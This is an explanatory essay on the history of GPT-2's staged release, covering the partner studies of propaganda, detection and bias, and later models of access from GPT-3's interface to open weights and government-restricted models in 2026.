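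On balance, OpenAI's dataset of outputs met much of the need that Grover's creators described, without giving anyone the weights. But it could not help with fine-tuned models, so defenders preparing for text like CTEC's still needed the weights.

### What became of the Texas project

The University of Texas had taken on this problem, along with detection across different models. The November report contained findings from Cornell and CTEC but none from Texas.

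*Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text* (Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues, 2022) is a likely result of the project. The paper, from the university's Applied Research Laboratories, studied fine-tuned GPT-2. The connection is an inference from the subject, the university and the name of one author, Ravi Srinivasan, which matches that of someone OpenAI thanked in its 2019 report. If it is correct, this result came far too late to influence the release, and it used the 355M model, which had been public since May 2019.

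Rodriguez and colleagues imagined an adversary who fine-tunes GPT-2 to write fake scientific abstracts, mostly biomedical ones. The defender does not have that model, so they train a detector on the output of a substitute. Without any labelled examples from the adversary, the detector reached at most 67% accuracy, even when the substitute also generated biomedical abstracts. With 100 labelled abstracts, half real and half fake, the best version reached about 91%. If the substitute generated physics abstracts instead, the defender needed about 500 labelled examples. An expert could label that many in a reasonable time, so a defender who can obtain some of the adversary's text can still detect the fakes, although fine-tuning makes this harder.

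False positives became a serious problem when the researchers moved from testing single passages to checking whether a whole paper contained at least one synthetic paragraph. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human-written paragraphs will flag at least one in about 87% of human-written papers with 40 paragraphs. In tests on a collection where half the papers had been altered, the method caught nearly every altered paper, but only about 55% of the papers it flagged had been altered. Ignoring short paragraphs, where most errors occurred, helped when much of a paper was fake, but the detector then missed nearly two-thirds of the altered papers that had only one fake paragraph.

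The study did not settle the other Texas question, because the adversary and the defender both used GPT-2. Rodriguez and colleagues left newer models such as GPT-3 for later work.

### From GPT-3 to the present

In 2020, CTEC used GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, through an academic access programme. McGuffie and Newhouse found that it no longer needed fine-tuning, the main obstacle in their first study. Each fine-tuned GPT-2 had taken hours to train and could write only in the style of its training texts. With GPT-3, a user could put a few examples in the prompt and get more text of the same kind, then switch to another ideology or format by changing the examples. The model could imitate a forum discussion between several people, answer questions as a committed believer in a conspiracy theory would, and write in Russian.

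McGuffie and Newhouse took their examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt to avoid choosing only the best results. They assessed the texts against features that earlier research had linked to radicalisation, such as a strong group identity and the appearance of a large movement. This was still their own reading, and they again called for a survey to test whether people would believe such texts. They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more about copies of GPT-3 without any. That part of their warning has come true, since open models more capable than GPT-3 are now free to download.

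Other researchers later ran a survey close to the missing one. For *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, they asked experts to judge synthetic text in the style of Islamic State magazines and of posts on incel forums, online communities of men who blame women for their lack of relationships. The texts scored high on credibility and confused leading specialists. These results are much better evidence than word counts that a model can imitate an extremist group's language, but they do not show that the texts would win recruits.

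Detection has had a mixed record since 2019. OpenAI launched a new detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was not accurate enough. Commercial detectors have improved since then. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared three of them with an open-source detector built on RoBERTa. The commercial detectors did better, and the best, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human. But even a correct flag is now weaker evidence of a campaign than it was in 2019. CTEC could treat signs of a language model as suspicious because few people used one. Today, someone whose post is flagged may have only wanted help with their English.

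In 2019 the Middlebury Institute predicted that language models would "likely become one of the main tools in extremists' information arsenals". Extremists have since used AI. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, Islamic State supporters circulated news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. In June 2025, American federal authorities said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, the previous month had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The Atlantic Council has warned that extremist chatbots could talk to potential recruits individually and leave only the final vetting to people, but this is mostly a forecast.

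By mid-2026 there was still little public evidence that generative AI had fundamentally changed terrorism, rather than just making some of the work faster and cheaper. A Hudson Institute study of the Islamic State similarly found that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens more likely ones, such as propaganda. The institute added that small gains in efficiency can build into large effects over time.

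## November 2019 and after: the release report and what became of early access

OpenAI published the 1.5B model on 5 November 2019, along with the final version of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The report argued that nobody seemed to be misusing GPT-2, that the largest model was only slightly more convincing than the 774M model, and that comparable models were already public. The last argument was the strongest. The bias research planned for the release was unfinished. OpenAI offered access to its next language model, GPT-3, through an interface instead of publishing the weights.

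### What changed between August and November

The report has two versions. The first came out with the 774M model in August and had eight authors, seven from OpenAI and Ariel Herbert-Voss from Harvard. The November version had fifteen. The new authors included Kreps and McCain, who ran the Cornell surveys, and Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie of CTEC. None came from the Oregon or Texas projects.

The November version added the partners' findings, more work on detection, and bias tests of the 1.5B model. It also changed the conclusion about misuse. In August, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they had seen "minimal potential for misuse", but in November they wrote of "minimal evidence of planned misuse". The second claim is easier to defend, because observing what people do with the model doesn't show what they could do with it. CTEC had meanwhile shown that extremists could adapt the model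 for propaganda, so its potential for misuse was not minimal.

A footnote in the November version corrected an earlier finding about model size. In August, Solaiman and colleagues had reported that one hand-picked 774M story scored higher than every 1.5B story, and they were confident that quality rose with size only as far as the 774M. In Cornell's October survey, which used unselected stories, the 1.5B scored slightly higher on average. The correction slightly weakened the case for release, since the largest model now seemed to offer a propagandist a small advantage instead of none.

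### Watching for misuse

OpenAI sorted possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. People in the lowest tier had little of either, and might be ideologues or just curious. Solaiman and colleagues compared them to the internet trolls who had goaded Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, into posting offensive messages. People in the middle tier could program well enough to build something harmful, such as a tool for posting spam. The top tier consisted of advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state.

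OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and a few who announced plans to do so, but no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI thought it had been prompted by press coverage of the company's own February announcement, which had warned of misuse.

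OpenAI could learn something from this monitoring about the lower two tiers but very little about the top one. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting state-level groups. Skilled criminals have little reason to discuss their plans on a public forum, and because detectors struggled with fine-tuned text, a competent campaign could have been running unnoticed.

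OpenAI kept its monitoring methods secret because people would leave any forum they knew it was watching. The precaution was reasonable, and researchers who study extremists face the same problem. But the secrecy left outsiders unable to judge how thorough the search had been.

Another weakness was the timing, since the 774M model had been public for only eleven weeks when OpenAI released the 1.5B model. Solaiman and colleagues themselves expected malicious groups to be slow to build language models into their operations, so seeing little misuse in eleven weeks is about what one would expect whether or not misuse was coming.

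### Why OpenAI released the 1.5B model anyway

Cornell's findings favoured release, while CTEC's work on propaganda and OpenAI's own work on detection gave reasons for caution. OpenAI published the cautionary findings alongside Cornell's. They were not strong reasons to withhold the 1.5B model, since anyone could already fine-tune the 774M model.

OpenAI had never said in advance how credible the text would have to be, how poorly detectors would have to perform, or how much misuse there would have to be for it to stop the release. It could therefore have reconciled almost any finding with release. OpenAI also wanted to complete the process so that other developers would have "a test case of a full staged release", a reason that did not depend on the findings.

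Solaiman and colleagues also pointed to good uses of GPT-2, including code completion, grammar correction, games, poetry and chatbots. Developers had built these without the 1.5B weights, so the examples showed that GPT-2 was useful but not how much the largest version would add.

The better argument was that withholding the model no longer achieved much. Besides the copy from Brown University, there was now CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that the software company Salesforce had published in September. Users could steer CTRL by specifying a style, such as that of Reddit's forum for conspiracy theories. Sceptics had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to propagandists, so CTRL was more worrying in this respect. Grover's creators publicly released their largest version the same month, reasoning that several similar models were already available.

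A senior member of OpenAI admitted to Shevlane that the spread of such models had contributed to the decision to release the 1.5B model. That reason is sound even if the forum monitoring missed a great deal. But it also suggests that rival releases affected the timing at least as much as the partners' research did.

OpenAI released its best detector at the same time. It acknowledged that this would help adversaries test their text and evade detection, but judged that researchers needed the detector too.

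### The bias tests and the missing Oregon probes

Solaiman and colleagues imagined a full set of bias probes, prompts that reveal what a model tends to write about a subject, covering subjects from race and gender to belief in conspiracy theories. In August they hoped to use Oregon's probes to document the 1.5B model if they released it. In November the probes were still in development, and the report no longer mentioned that hope. Oregon's project did not inform the decision to release the model. The report contains no results from Oregon, and OpenAI's release announcement mentions only its own bias tests.

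In OpenAI's tests, staff gave the 774M and 1.5B models the same prompt, collected at least 100 outputs, and sorted them by hand into categories such as male, female or genderless.

| Subject of the prompt | What the models tended to write |
|---|---|
| A criminal | The criminal was a man |
| A victim | Slightly more often a man; men suffered shootings and beatings, women sexual and domestic violence |
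| A police suspect | The suspect was "white" or "black", rarely anything else |
| God | Christian text, with some philosophy and video games |
| A sentence in Bangla about eating bananas | English, or Bangla characters that made no sense |

The two models did not differ significantly on gender, race or religion. The 1.5B model answered the Bangla prompt in Bangla or related languages more often, though much of its output was still gibberish.

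The finding of no difference is weak because the tests could have missed a substantial change. With 100 outputs per model, if a pattern appeared in half of one model's outputs, its frequency in the other's would have had to differ by roughly 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. The tests also used very few prompts, and Solaiman and colleagues warned that replacing "suspect" with a word such as "lawbreaker" might change the result.

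Deciding what counts as bias is a deeper problem. Men made up 73% of people arrested in the United States in 2017, so a model that usually makes criminals male may be repeating a stereotype, reflecting the facts, or both. Other researchers were already exploring a more informative test, which puts different groups in otherwise identical prompts and compares how favourably the model writes about each. Solaiman and colleagues presented their tests as preliminary, writing that the field had no standard methods for studying bias and "no unbiased researchers".

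OpenAI put its findings into a model card, a short document that describes a model's limits and suitable uses, and published it with the code. Users could learn from the card what to watch for, but nobody could use it to object beforehand because it came out with the weights.

### Three recommendations to other labs

Solaiman and colleagues ended with three recommendations. The first was to develop frameworks for weighing the benefits of publication against its harms, with help from people outside AI. OpenAI had found this weighing difficult and had no settled method to pass on. In March 2019 it had helped the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other organisations, host a dinner on the subject. According to Shevlane, the guests disagreed about whether company labs should check papers for possible misuse before publishing them, although a leader of one major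 lab left keen to consider it.

The second recommendation was to build legal and technical infrastructure so that many groups could study a model's risks before its release. OpenAI had negotiated separately with each prospective partner and offered its agreement as a template, but Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard way of sharing models would suit everyone. They identified three problems:

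- **Scale.** Individual negotiations take too long. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models under the same terms, as some genomics projects do with data.
- **Leaks.** Every additional partner increases the chance that someone will steal or publish the weights.
- **Fairness.** Private sharing can leave out researchers who cannot afford much computing power, and a company may have a commercial interest in whom it chooses.

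Admitting more researchers would be fairer and allow more checks on each finding, but it would also make a leak more likely. OpenAI's choice of four partners favoured security. Grover's creators admitted far more groups, but vetted applicants largely by searching for their names online.

The third recommendation was for labs to talk to each other before publishing. In February, OpenAI had not known whether other labs were about to release something similar, and it was later largely unable to find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had got. Salesforce discussed the ethics of CTRL with the Partnership on AI but never contacted OpenAI's policy team. A conversation would not necessarily have changed Salesforce's mind, since its researchers argued that voluntary restraint by scientists was not an adequate way to govern misuse.

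### GPT-3 and structured access

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, without giving customers the weights. It gave three reasons: selling access would pay for its research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and it could cut off anyone who misused them. OpenAI reviewed each customer's product before launch, asking who would use it and how freely they could generate text. It banned uses such as spam and radicalisation.

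Outside researchers now had a smaller role. OpenAI started an academic programme with very few participants, including the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The programme soon had tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI gave priority to work on fairness and representation, the subject on which the 2019 partnership had produced the least. These researchers were studying a product OpenAI was already selling, whereas the GPT-2 partners were supposed to help decide whether to release a model at all.

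Access then widened for commercial users. OpenAI (2020) announced in September that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. According to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021), OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately. OpenAI's later Researcher Access Program, which reopened to applications in February 2025, offers researchers credits to spend on its products. The credits solve much of the problem of scale but don't give researchers access to the weights.

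*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that arrangements like GPT-3's, which it called "structured access", were better than GPT-2's staged release. Structured access lets people use a model but prevents them from altering or copying it. With GPT-2, OpenAI had chosen only which files to publish and when. Shevlane considered this crude control, because a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and because a developer cannot take back a published file or see what people do with it.

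One objection to structured access is that it leaves the developer in charge of who may use a powerful technology. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and could require developers to admit outside researchers. On this view, publishing the weights leaves each person free to use a model but gives the public no say over how others use it. The reply is persuasive in principle, but it depends on institutions that did not exist when OpenAI launched GPT-3. An interface also does not guarantee that the developer will stop misuse. The operators of DC Weekly, the fake news site with ties to Russia, used GPT-3 in 2023 although OpenAI had never published the model's weights.

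### Degrees of release

Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report, later moved to Hugging Face, which hosts open models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six options, from fully closed to fully open: keeping a system private, releasing it in stages, letting people use it on the developer's website, offering a programming interface, publishing the weights, and publishing everything, including the training data. GPT-2 is the main example of staged release. Solaiman found that developers had restricted language models more often since GPT-2, especially large companies with powerful models. This does not show that GPT-2 caused the change, since companies also had more to sell by then.

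Solaiman's other example of staged release shows that the worry about leaks was justified. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

Publishing a model's weights does not mean everyone can use them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. OpenAI's closed GPT-4 cost $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to it. A university group with a small budget might therefore find the closed model easier to use, though it could not inspect the weights. In 2019, having the weights was much closer to being able to use them, because GPT-2 was small enough for many researchers to run themselves.

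### Open weights in 2025 and restricted models in 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. It released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the same day, under a licence that allows commercial use. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the "high" capability level in its published safety framework. This was a clear improvement on 2019, when OpenAI had no stated limit to test against, although OpenAI still set the limit, ran the tests and made the decision itself.

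The most capable models have gone the other way, and in 2026 the American government became involved in deciding who could use one.

| Model | Who gets access | For what purpose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 774M and 1.5B, before release | Four partners, some with the weights | Studying misuse, detection and bias | OpenAI |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Approved customers and a few academics, through an interface | Building products; some research | OpenAI |
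| gpt-oss, 2025 | Anyone, with the weights | Almost anything | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, at first, 2026 | A short list of trusted partners | Early use while limiting security risks | The US government, customer by customer |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 2026 | Organisations whose applications succeed | Cybersecurity and biomedical research | Anthropic |

In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of trusted partners before its wider release, and OpenAI complied. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, and it was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

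This resembles staged release, but OpenAI staggered GPT-2 by model size and GPT-5.6 by customer. "Partners" meant researchers whose findings were supposed to inform the next release in 2019, but customers whom officials had approved in 2026. Government control addresses the complaint that a company should not make such decisions alone, but it does not by itself give independent researchers access.

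Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2, released to the public in November 2026, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 instead. The GPT-2 partners got early access to a model that everyone could download a few months later, whereas access to Mythos depends on who the applicants are and what work they do.
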